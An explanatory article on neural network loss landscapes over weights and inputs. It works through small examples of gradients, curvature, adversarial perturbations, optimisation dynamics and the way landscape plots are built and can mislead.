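# Loss landscapes of neural networks and what they show about robustness to changed inputs

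## What is a loss landscape?

A loss landscape shows how a neural network's loss changes when the network or its input changes. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct answer. If we treat the loss as height and the quantities that affect it as positions on a map, we get a surface with slopes, valleys and ridges.

The loss depends on both the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers that training changes, and its input, which an attacker can change. "Loss landscape" on its own usually means the surface over the weights. But whether a network is robust, meaning that its predictions stay the same under small changes to its input, depends on the surface over the inputs. The two surfaces can differ a good deal, even for the same network at the same point in training.

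### One function, two landscapes

A neural network is a function of its input x and its weights θ. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) build this function from neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

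A layer with m inputs and n neurons has n(m + 1) adjustable numbers, or weights, counting biases. A network for images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 784 inputs, 100 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs, has 100 · 785 + 10 · 101 = 79,510 weights, which is very few by current standards.

For one example, with input x and correct answer y (the label), write the loss as ℓ(x, y; θ). Training uses the average over N such examples:

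L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(x_N, y_N; θ)]

Software such as *FuNNscope* (2022), an interactive viewer, draws a loss landscape by computing L(θ) at many settings of the weights. Petersen and Zech call the average loss the empirical risk, and formally define the loss landscape as the graph of this risk over all possible weights. For the small image network, that graph lies in a space of 79,511 dimensions, one for each weight and one for the loss. Any plot of it on a page is therefore a slice, which shows the loss along one line or plane through the space of weights.

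That is the weight loss landscape, in which the data are fixed and the weights vary. The same function ℓ(x, y; θ) gives the input loss landscape if we fix the weights and the label of one example and vary its input. For the small image network, this landscape has 784 horizontal dimensions, one per pixel.

Lecture notes from MIT present training and attack as two optimisation problems that use the same loss function. Training searches for the θ that minimises the loss on the training examples. An attack keeps θ fixed and searches a permitted set for the change δ that maximises ℓ(x + δ, y; θ). Training therefore moves down the weight loss landscape, while an attack moves up the input loss landscape.

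The whole training set has a single weight loss landscape, while each example has its own input loss landscape. Each training step changes the weights, and therefore the input loss landscape of every example. An attacker who alters a test image doesn't change the weight loss landscape, because the training data stay the same.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier with two inputs and two weights is enough to make both landscapes concrete. It has no middle layer and no bias. It computes a score

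s = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. Its loss is the logistic loss, with the natural logarithm:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·s))

If the score is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label, the loss is close to zero. At a score of zero, where the classifier gives both labels equal probability, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. If the score has the wrong sign, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the score's magnitude.

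With weights w = (3, −1), input x = (1, 1) and label +1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The classifier's answer is therefore correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^−2) = 0.127. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88.1% for the right answer.

### Slope

The gradient is the vector of slopes, one for each coordinate. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient over the weights by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back towards the input. Continuing one step further, to the input, gives the gradient over the input with little extra computation. An attacker who has a copy of the network can therefore use backpropagation too, as the person who trained it did.

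In the small classifier the chain rule takes two lines. The weights and the inputs affect the loss only through the score, and at a score of 2 the loss falls by 0.119 per unit of score. The score, in turn, changes at the rate x when the weights move and at the rate w when the inputs move. Hence:

gradient over the weights = −0.119 · (1, 1)

gradient over the inputs = −0.119 · (3, −1) = (−0.358, 0.119)

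Each gradient is a multiple of the vector held fixed, so the steepest change is along the input (1, 1) when the weights vary and along the weights (3, −1) when the input varies.

A training step subtracts the gradient over the weights, usually after multiplying it by a small number called the step size. With a step size of 1 (large, but convenient), the weights move from (3, −1) to (3.119, −0.881), and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.101. An attacker instead adds the gradient over the inputs. With the same step size, the input moves from (1, 1) to (0.642, 1.119), and the loss rises to 0.369. The attacker's step changes the loss far more, mostly because the weight vector (3, −1) is longer than the input vector (1, 1), which makes the loss surface steeper over the inputs here. Its slope is 0.377 per unit of distance over the inputs and 0.169 over the weights.

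### Contour lines

A contour line on a loss landscape joins points of equal loss, just as one on a map joins points of equal height. The surface is steep where the lines are close together. At any point where the gradient is not zero, it is perpendicular to the contour line, because moving along the line doesn't change the loss and so the gradient has no component in that direction.

For the small classifier, equal loss means equal score. On the map of the weights, with x fixed at (1, 1), the contour line through the current weights is w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are also on this line, so they give the same loss on this example, 0.127. All the contour lines on this map are straight, parallel and perpendicular to x.

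On the map of the inputs, with w fixed at (3, −1), the contour line through the current input is 3x₁ − x₂ = 2, which also passes through (0, −2) and (2, 4). All the contour lines are perpendicular to w. The most important one is the decision boundary, 3x₁ = x₂, where the score is zero and the answer flips from +1 to −1.

The contour lines over the weights are straight only because there is a single training example. If we add a second example, x = (−1, 1) with label −1, the current weights give it a score of −4, which has the correct sign, and a loss of 0.018. The average loss over the two examples is then 0.073. The surface over the weights is now the average of two ramps that slope in different directions, so its contour lines bend. The input loss landscape of the first example stays the same until the next training step changes the weights.

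### Curvature

The gradient gives the slope of the loss surface at a point, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the surface bends there. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate j changes. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along the corresponding eigenvectors. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface bends upwards in that direction, like a bowl, and a negative one means that it bends downwards, like a dome. A point where the gradient is zero is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

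(The Hessian is also enormous. Over the weights of the small image network it has 79,510 rows and as many columns, about 6.3 billion entries, so people normally compute a few of its eigenvalues and leave the rest alone.)

In the small example classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 0.881 · 0.119 = 0.105. The curvature over the weights in the direction of x is this value times the squared length of x, or 0.105 · 2 = 0.210. The curvature over the inputs in the direction of w is five times as large, because the squared length of w is 10, which gives 0.105 · 10 = 1.05. In both cases the curvature along the contour line is zero.

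In a deep network, the loss also curves because the network's output does. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) splits the curvature of the loss over the inputs into two parts. One comes from the curvature of the network's output. The other comes from the outer product of the output's gradient with itself, which is the table of products of every pair of the gradient's entries, and it is present even when the output does not curve. The small classifier has only this outer-product part because its score is a linear function of the input. Petersen and Zech derive a corresponding split over the weights for the squared-error loss, where the part from the output's curvature is proportional to the errors on the training examples. If a network fits every training example perfectly, that part is zero, and the remaining part cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

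Slope and curvature together predict what a small move will do. For a change δ to the input, with gradient g and Hessian H,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

We can test the formula on the attacker's step above. The slope alone predicts that the loss will rise by 0.142. Curvature adds 0.075, for a total of 0.217, and the true rise is 0.242. For a step that long, the second-order formula is a decent approximation, but the slope alone is a poor one. For a much shorter step, the slope alone would have been nearly as accurate as the full formula.

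### How far the attacker may go

The interesting question is what a small change to an image can do. An attacker who could change the image without limit wouldn't need gradients, because they could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a wombat, and the different answer would prove nothing. Two definitions of "small" are in common use.

- The Euclidean norm of a change is its ordinary length: square the entries, add them up and take the root.
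- The max norm is the size of the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

The change (0.3, −0.4) has a Euclidean norm of 0.5 and a max norm of 0.4. The two norms can differ much more in many dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 784 pixels of a small image change by 0.1 each, the max norm of the change is 0.1, but its Euclidean norm is 0.1 · √784 = 2.8. The norms can also disagree about which of two changes is larger. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of norm 1 by both measures, so it is smaller than the change to all 784 pixels in the Euclidean norm but ten times larger in the max norm.

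The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually measured in the max norm. The course slides *Adversarial examples* put this informally as letting the attacker change the brightness of each pixel by at most ε. For an image with two pixels, the permitted inputs fill a square around the image with sides of length 2ε under the max norm, or a disc under the Euclidean norm.

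An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Petersen and Zech define this by three conditions on the original input x and the altered input x′: the distance between them is within the budget; they have the same true class, so a person would give both the same label; and the network classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly. Under this definition, an input that the network already misclassifies has no adversarial examples.

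In the small classifier, the decision boundary lies at a Euclidean distance of 2/√10 = 0.63 from the input (1, 1). Moving slightly past it in the direction of the gradient gives x′ = (0.37, 1.21), where the score is −0.10, the answer is −1, and the loss has risen to 0.744. If the correct label at x′ is still +1, which has to be stipulated in a toy problem, and the budget is large enough, x′ is an adversarial example. The change is (−0.63, 0.21), with a max norm of 0.63 and a Euclidean norm of 0.66. A budget means little without its norm, because a budget of 0.65 allows this change under the max norm but not under the Euclidean norm.

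Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 950. The network's ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget, so a reported figure should name both. A single step that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries might find those 400 adversarial examples, while a long search from many starting points might find them for another 100 images, lowering the same network's robust accuracy to 45%.

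## How well does the picture of a walker in the mountains describe training?

People usually explain training with a story about walkers lost in fog on a mountain. They want to get down but can't see the valley, so they measure the slope where they stand, walk a short way in the steepest downhill direction, and measure again. Measuring takes time and they want to be down before dark, so they can't stop after every pace. But if they walk too far between measurements, they may pass the bottom and start up the other side.

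The walker's position stands for the network's weights, and the height of the ground stands for the loss. The instrument the walker uses to measure the slope corresponds to differentiation, and the distance walked between measurements corresponds to the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by −η · g, where g is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

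Training differs from walking in at least two ways. The step size η is a multiplier, so the distance covered is η times the steepness, and the steps shorten as the ground levels out even if η stays fixed. Gradient descent also jumps from one point to the next, so it can pass over a valley floor or a ridge without computing the loss there, whereas a walker crosses all the ground between two measurements.

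### Overshooting and zigzagging

The picture of a walker in the mountains describes training best in a long, narrow valley. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use an example with a curvature of 20 across the valley and 1 along it. If a is the position across the valley and b the position along it, the loss is 10a² + ½b², and its minimum is at (0, 0).

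Suppose the walker starts at (1, 10), where the loss is 60 and the gradient is (20, 10). The minimum is ten times further away along the valley than across it, but the ground is twice as steep across it. With a step size of 0.09, the first step moves the walker by (−1.8, −0.9), onto the opposite wall. Each step multiplies a by 1 − 20η and b by 1 − η, where η is the step size, which gives the following positions for two step sizes.

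| Step | a (η = 0.09) | b | Loss | a (η = 0.11) | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 60.0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 60.0 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 9.10 | 47.8 | −1.20 | 8.90 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 8.28 | 38.4 | 1.44 | 7.92 | 52.1 |
| 3 | −0.51 | 7.54 | 31.0 | −1.73 | 7.05 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 6.86 | 25.2 | 2.07 | 6.27 | 62.7 |

With η = 0.09, the walker zigzags between the walls, but the swings shrink. With η = 0.11, the swings grow by a fifth with each step, and after four steps the walker is higher up than at the start, even though b has fallen at every step. The swings grow whenever η is above 0.1. More generally, gradient descent on a quadratic surface diverges if the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η.

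With very short steps, the walker avoids the zigzag but takes much longer. It needs 69 steps to halve the distance along the valley with η = 0.01, compared with 8 with η = 0.09. The steep walls limit how long the steps can be, which slows the walker along the whole valley.

### Pits and passes

A walker who only goes downhill could get stuck in a hollow far above the real valley. This is a reasonable worry on a surface with two horizontal dimensions, but hollows become rare with thousands of dimensions, because the ground has to rise in every direction at once. Suppose that at each point with no slope, a separate coin toss decides whether each direction curves up or down. One such point in four is a hollow when there are two directions, but only about one in 10³⁰ when there are 100, with almost all the others being saddle points.

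Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are a bigger obstacle to training than bad minima. The coin toss simplifies their argument, which starts from a result in statistical physics about random functions of many variables. In those functions, the higher a point with no slope is, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it. A minimum, where no direction leads down, is therefore very likely to have a loss close to the lowest possible.

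A neural network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues checked whether its points with no slope follow the same pattern as those of random functions. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Starting near weights that training had passed through, they ran Newton's method, which converges to nearby points with no slope, whether these are minima or saddles. As in random functions, the points with higher loss had more downhill directions. Many curvatures were also close to zero, so the loss around these points is nearly flat in many directions.

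The flat ground matters because it makes a saddle slow to leave. On the surface 5x² − y², gradient descent from (1, 0.001) with a step size of 0.05 halves x and increases y by a tenth at each step. After ten steps the loss is almost exactly zero, and over the next 38 steps it falls by less than 0.01. It then drops below −1 at step 73. Anyone who stopped after 40 steps would think they had found a minimum, and a plot of the loss along x alone would look like one.

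Something similar may have happened in a larger network that learned to compress and rebuild images of digits. Ordinary training stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. When Dauphin and colleagues switched to a method they had designed to leave saddles quickly, the error fell to 0.57. This is good evidence that the walker had not reached the bottom of a pit, but only weak evidence that a saddle caused the stall. The direct counts of downhill directions come from networks that were tiny even by the standards of 2014.

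### Are the minima separate valleys?

Saddles tend to slow a walker rather than trap it. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from a random start almost surely converges to a minimum rather than a saddle. The paper's own experiments examined the loss surface between minima.

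Two networks trained from different random weights can be joined by a path along which the error stays low, whereas we would expect two walkers who set out from different places to reach different valleys with high ground in between. Garipov and colleagues trained an image classifier, VGG-16, twice on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. Along the straight line between the two results, the test error rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. They then fixed the ends of a curve at the two results and gave it one movable control point. At each step they picked a random point on the curve, computed the gradient there, and moved the control point to lower the loss. The resulting curve was 55% longer than the straight line, and the test error along it never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as at its ends.

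Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently, using a technique from molecular physics. They connected two minima with a chain of weight settings and moved each setting downhill at right angles to the chain, adding more settings where the loss was still high. They used ten minima for each type of network. For the modern image classifiers they tested, the training loss along the paths stayed close to its value at the minima, while the test error rose slightly. The minima were functionally different networks, since the sets of images that any two misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

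Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima are better seen as parts of one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended this finding from single paths between networks to regions with many dimensions that join several trained networks.

These results change the picture of the landscape more than the picture of how training moves through it. The search for a path starts with both ends known, whereas a walker in fog can't see the destination, and none of these experiments shows ordinary training following such a path. Some low-loss paths are also much narrower than the word "valley" implies, so a small step to the side raises the loss sharply. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, searched for paths where the loss stays low even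 if the weights move slightly to the side. On CIFAR-10, the variance of the loss along the path fell from 0.056 to 0.0021. The network at the midpoint was also up to 6.09 percentage points more accurate on severely blurred images than the midpoint of an ordinary path.

### The edge of stability

In the worked example, the walker bounces higher and higher up the walls if the curvature exceeds 2/η. We would therefore expect successful training to stay where the curvature is below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues measured this in 2021 using full-batch training, in which every step uses all the training examples. They tracked the sharpness, which they define as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

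In one run, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the most curved direction, as in the right half of the table, and the loss jumped after about 215 steps. The loss then started to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. On a quadratic surface, the swings would have kept growing.

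Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in many kinds of network. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold.

Staying below the threshold throughout training is possible but very slow. For one version of VGG, the sharpness along a path of extremely short steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size safe everywhere on this path would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

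The threshold for a step size of 0.16 is only 12.5, so the long steps must have led through much less curved parts of the landscape. The mountain picture is most wrong here, because the step size helps determine which terrain training crosses, whereas the walker only picks a stride to suit the terrain.

Why the bouncing doesn't get out of hand was an open question in 2021. The answer in Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, building on earlier work, is that the bouncing itself lowers the curvature. A two-variable valley from *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025), where it serves to study noisy training, makes this easy to see. The loss is

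c(y) + ½a(y)x²

where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, c(y) is the height of the floor and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. The slope along the valley is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x². On the floor, x is zero and the walker simply follows the floor down. Away from the floor, the second term pushes the walker towards wider parts of the valley, and it grows with the square of the swing.

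Suppose that for each unit of distance along the valley, the floor drops by 1 and the curvature of the walls rises by 10. The slope along the valley is then −1 + 5x², where x is the walker's distance from the center line. Once the walker swings more than about 0.45 to either side, this slope turns positive and the walker moves back to where the valley is wider. If the curvature there is below 2/η, where η is the step size, the swings shrink and the walker can go forward again.

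The 2024 paper averages out the swings to get an equation for the smooth path down the middle, called the central flow. The loss falls steadily along this path, but the measured loss goes up and down because it also includes the walker's height on the walls. The equation closely predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks, although its derivation is informal and it covers only full-batch training.

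It also leaves open why the sharpness rises. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and if the effective step size allows the increase. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold, 2/η, from a relation between consecutive steps. The edge of stability is well documented, but researchers are still working out how to explain it.

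### Moving ground and the river valley

Hardly anyone trains a large network with the full batch. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses the loss on a small random batch of examples, so the ground changes shape under the walker each time. For the two-example classifier from the previous section, the downhill direction at the weights (3, −1) is (1, 1) for the first example and (1, −1) for the second. Whether the second weight goes up or down therefore depends on which example the batch contains.

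With random batches, the 2/η rule no longer holds exactly. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, although longer steps and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness.

For language models, the most useful revision of the mountain picture accounts for this noise. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain a training schedule that keeps the step size constant for most of the run and cuts it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than under the usual schedule, which shrinks the step size gradually. The loss then drops sharply in the final phase and often ends up lower than under the usual schedule.

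Their explanation is that the loss surface resembles a deep valley with a river at the bottom. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points in the least curved direction. The loss is the height of the river plus the walker's height above it. Batch noise keeps the walker bouncing on the hillsides, at a height above the river roughly proportional to the step size, while the distance travelled downstream grows with the sum of all the steps. Long steps therefore speed up progress downstream but raise the current loss. When the step size falls, the walker sinks to the river and the progress shows up as a lower loss.

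To test this, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and saved copies after 20 and 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). They computed the loss along the straight line between the two copies. With a constant step size, the line crossed a valley, with lower loss between the copies than at either end. In a second run that reduced the step size over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the earlier copy to the later one.

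Both results fit the river valley picture, but each covers only a single line through a space of 124 million dimensions, and the theorem about noisy training assumes a straight river. The practical evidence is perhaps stronger. If the picture is right, the final phase of training also moves the walker downstream, so resuming from the weights before that phase, as the original schedule does, loses that progress. A schedule that resumes from the later weights gave better results for models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

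Wen and colleagues also suggest that the steep hillsides come from ambiguity in the text. In their toy language, each city has its own mix of first names, and the model has to predict a name from the city. At the minimum, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. If everyone in the city is called Ken, the curvature is 0. If half are called Ken and the other half share one other name, it is 0.5. Predictable facts would thus lie along the river and ambiguous ones across it. It is less certain that this holds for real text.

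*Through the River* (2025) points out that others have described much the same terrain under names such as "ravine" and "ill-conditioned valley". *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) adds momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Momentum helps there mainly by permitting longer steps, which speed up travel along the river. In the quadratic example, the standard form of momentum raises the curvature threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share carried over. With β = 0.9, the longest safe step in the valley with curvature 20 rises from 0.10 to 0.19.

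In the revised picture, the walker is going down a gorge, and their height at any moment is a poor guide to how far they have come. Distance is also an unreliable guide because, unlike distance on a real mountain, it depends on how the weights are scaled. Draxler and colleagues note that in many networks we can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide the next layer's by the same constant without changing any output.

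### The attacker as climber

An attacker is also a walker, but one who tries to climb the input loss landscape, measuring the slope the same way as in training. This landscape is in some ways easier to walk on. The weights are fixed, so the ground normally stays still between steps, and distances are easy to interpret because pixel values lie on a fixed scale.

The attacker's difficulty is that the perturbation budget limits how far it can move from the starting point. But it can succeed without reaching a summit, because it only has to cross the decision boundary. The loss there can still be quite low, as in the small classifier. Much of what complicates training, such as long valleys and plateaus, matters because the walker has a long way to go. The attacker's success depends on how much the loss can rise within a short distance along the steepest of several hundred dimensions.

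## How are contour and three-dimensional plots of a trained network made?

Plotting the weight loss landscape requires computing the loss at many settings of the weights, most of which training never visits. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even with just two values for each of the small image network's 79,510 weights, the number of combinations has almost 24,000 digits. Plots therefore show slices of the landscape along a line or plane, and the choice of line or plane greatly affects how they look.

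### A line between two sets of weights

The simplest slice joins two settings of the weights, θ₀ and θ₁. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, computed the loss at a series of points

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α = 0 gives the first setting and α = 1 the second. No training happens along the way. For each α, the software mixes the two sets of weights in that proportion, loads the mixture into the network and computes the loss.

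They first took θ₀ as the random weights before training and θ₁ as the trained weights of a digit classifier. Along the line from θ₀ to θ₁, the loss was flat at first, then fell in a smooth, nearly convex curve. The sampled points could have missed small bumps, so they checked 200 points along the whole line and 200 more in each of its first and last hundredths, and found none. On the line between two separately trained networks, the loss rose to a barrier and then fell.

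A network with only two weights, which they also studied, reproduces both curves. Its output is w₁w₂x, and it has to learn to output 1 when x is 1, so its squared-error loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to the solution (1, 1), the loss is (1 − α²)². It falls only to 0.88 a quarter of the way along, then to 0.56 halfway and 0 at the end. The straight line from (1, 1) to another solution, (−1, −1), passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

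Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that training succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise. Later work weakened the evidence for this. Frankle (2020) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* and got the same smooth curve for handwritten digits, but not for larger networks. In two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the loss did not drop at any sampled point before the last.

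Frankle also started the line from weights saved during training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier appeared when the line started from about step 16 of 62,560, and it disappeared only when the line started thousands of steps into training. The smooth descent from the random start may therefore reflect how bad the random start is. Training doesn't follow the straight line, so we can't use the curve to learn what obstacles training met.

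### From a line to a surface

A surface plot needs a plane, which we can specify by a point and two directions. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a centre, θ*, usually the trained weights.
2. Choose two directions, δ and η. Each is a list of numbers with one entry per weight.
3. Choose a grid of values for α and β, and at each grid point compute f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).
4. Draw the results, either as contour lines or as a surface.

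For the two-weight network, take (1, 1) as the centre and let δ change only w₁ and η only w₂. Nine evaluations give a crude map:

| | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

A valley runs from the bottom left to the top right, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. Its true floor is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the loss is exactly zero, but only one grid point lies on that curve. Plotting software fills in the values between grid points, so a feature narrower than the grid spacing can vanish or change shape.

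Contour and surface plots show the same loss values. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) mostly uses contours because they make it easier to see irregular shapes and judge sharpness. A surface plot is more striking, but its front can hide its back, and stretching the vertical axis makes any valley look steeper.

Most of the computation is in the third step. A grid of 51 by 51 points has 2,601 settings of the weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so computing the full training loss at every point takes 2,601 passes over the data, or 130 million image evaluations. Li and colleagues trained their networks for only 300 passes. Even counting each training pass as three plotting passes, because it also computes gradients, the plot takes nearly three times as much computation as the training. The plot for a 56-layer network took about an hour on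 four graphics cards of the time. Their most detailed picture used 251 by 251 points, 24 times as many.

Using only a sample of the data greatly reduces the computation. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper on a training method, used the same 1,024 images at each of 1,600 grid points, which is about an eightieth of the work. A new sample at each point would have added bumps to the surface caused by changes in the images rather than in the weights.

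### Why the same network can look flat or sharp

Rescaling neighbouring layers, as mentioned in the last section, can leave a network's outputs unchanged, but it causes serious problems for plots. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 cancels the change.

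Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* how rescaling a network's weights changes its loss landscape. If we multiply the first layer's weights by c and divide the second layer's by c, the curvatures over the first layer fall by a factor of c² and those over the second rise by c². They proved that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum as sharp as we like. The original and rescaled networks give the same answer to every input, so they have the same test error and the same adversarial examples.

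In the two-weight network, only the product of the weights matters, so (10, 0.1) is as good a solution as (1, 1). The largest curvature at a solution is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to 0.04 when starting from (1, 1) and to 1.04 when starting from (10, 0.1). A plot with the same directions and axes would show a shallow basin around (1, 1) and a steep valley around (10, 0.1).

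Batch normalisation makes rescaling even easier. It standardises a layer's outputs over each batch of examples, which cancels any change in their overall size. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization for deep neural* (2021) points out that we can therefore rescale that layer without adjusting the next one. Rescaling can still affect further training. In the paper's experiments, rescaling networks by a factor of five partway through training produced large gradients that could push them towards weights that compute a different function.

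### Filter normalisation

Li and colleagues fix this by scaling the plotting directions along with the weights, one filter at a time. In an image network, a filter is the small set of weights that slides over the image to produce one output map. In an ordinary layer, it is the set of weights feeding one neuron.

They start from a direction d filled with random numbers from a normal distribution. For filter j in layer i, they then replace

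d_ij with (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The division gives each piece of the direction length 1, and the multiplication gives it the length of the matching filter. At α = 1, the plot therefore shows what happens when we add noise to each filter that is as large as the filter itself.

If we multiply every weight in the first layer by c and divide every weight in the second by c, the filter norms change by the same factors, and so does the normalised direction. For any α, the new weights θ* + αd are then a rescaled copy of the old ones, with the same outputs and loss, so the plot doesn't change. In the two-weight network, the direction (1, 1) at the first solution becomes (10, 0.1) at the second. A step of α = 0.1 leads to (1.1, 1.1) from the first solution and (11, 0.11) from the second. The weights multiply to 1.21 in both cases, so the loss is 0.04 in both.

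The remedy is incomplete, because rescaling a single neuron can still change the plot without changing what the network computes. Suppose we multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. A neuron in the next layer that had weights (1, 1) from two neurons now has (0.1, 1). These two weights belong to the same filter, whose norm falls from 1.41 to 1.005. At α = 1, a normalised direction with equal entries used to change each weight by 100%, but now it changes the first by 711% and the second by 71%.

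A plot made with filter normalisation doesn't show how the loss changes with the parameters left out of it. Li and colleagues held the batch normalisation parameters fixed, and an example command in *A library for computing loss landscapes for neural networks*, a packaged version of their code, also leaves out the biases.

Another way to deal with rescaling is to take the smallest total curvature among all rescaled versions of a network, as *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does. For the two-weight network, this is 4 at either solution. The method gives a number rather than a picture.

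### Batch size and weight decay

Li and colleagues used VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, to show how misleading an ordinary plot can be. They trained it on CIFAR-10 once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line through the two sets of trained weights. The small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum looked sharp, which fitted a popular belief that small batches find flat minima and that flat minima generalise better to new data.

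They then repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step. This time the large-batch minimum looked flatter, but small batches gave the lower test error in both experiments: 7.37% against 11.07% without weight decay, and 6.00% against 10.19% with it.

The reversal comes from the size of the weights. A pass over the data takes 391 steps with batches of 128 but only 7 with batches of 8,192, so weight decay shrank the small-batch weights far more often. A change of a given size then had a larger effect on the small-batch network, which made its minimum look sharp. Without weight decay, the weights grew during training, and the small-batch network ended up with larger weights than the large-batch one. Because of batch normalisation, these differences in size did not affect the outputs.

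With filter-normalised directions, the reversal disappeared, and the large-batch minima looked slightly sharper both with and without weight decay. This convincingly shows that the original plots were misleading, but it is weaker evidence that the new ones are right, because Li and colleagues defend filter normalisation partly by arguing that the sharpness it shows tracks test error. Scaling the directions by layer instead of by filter also cancels the effect of rescaling layers, but it produced a case where the flatter-looking network had the higher test error.

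### Skip connections

Li and colleagues' most famous pictures compare networks with and without skip connections. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which lets information bypass the layers in between. ResNets have skip connections, and the researchers removed them to make a second version of each ResNet.

The 20-layer networks looked much the same with or without skip connections. At 56 layers, the network without them had a jagged landscape in which large regions sloped away from the minimum, and at 110 layers the ground was rougher still and rose steeply in every plotted direction. With skip connections, the basin stayed smooth at all three depths. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10:

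| Layers | Skip connections | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0.29% | 7.37% |
| 20 | no | 0.56% | 8.18% |
| 56 | yes | 0.05% | 5.89% |
| 56 | no | 6.49% | 13.31% |
| 110 | yes | 0.04% | 5.79% |
| 110 | no | 8.73% | 16.44% |

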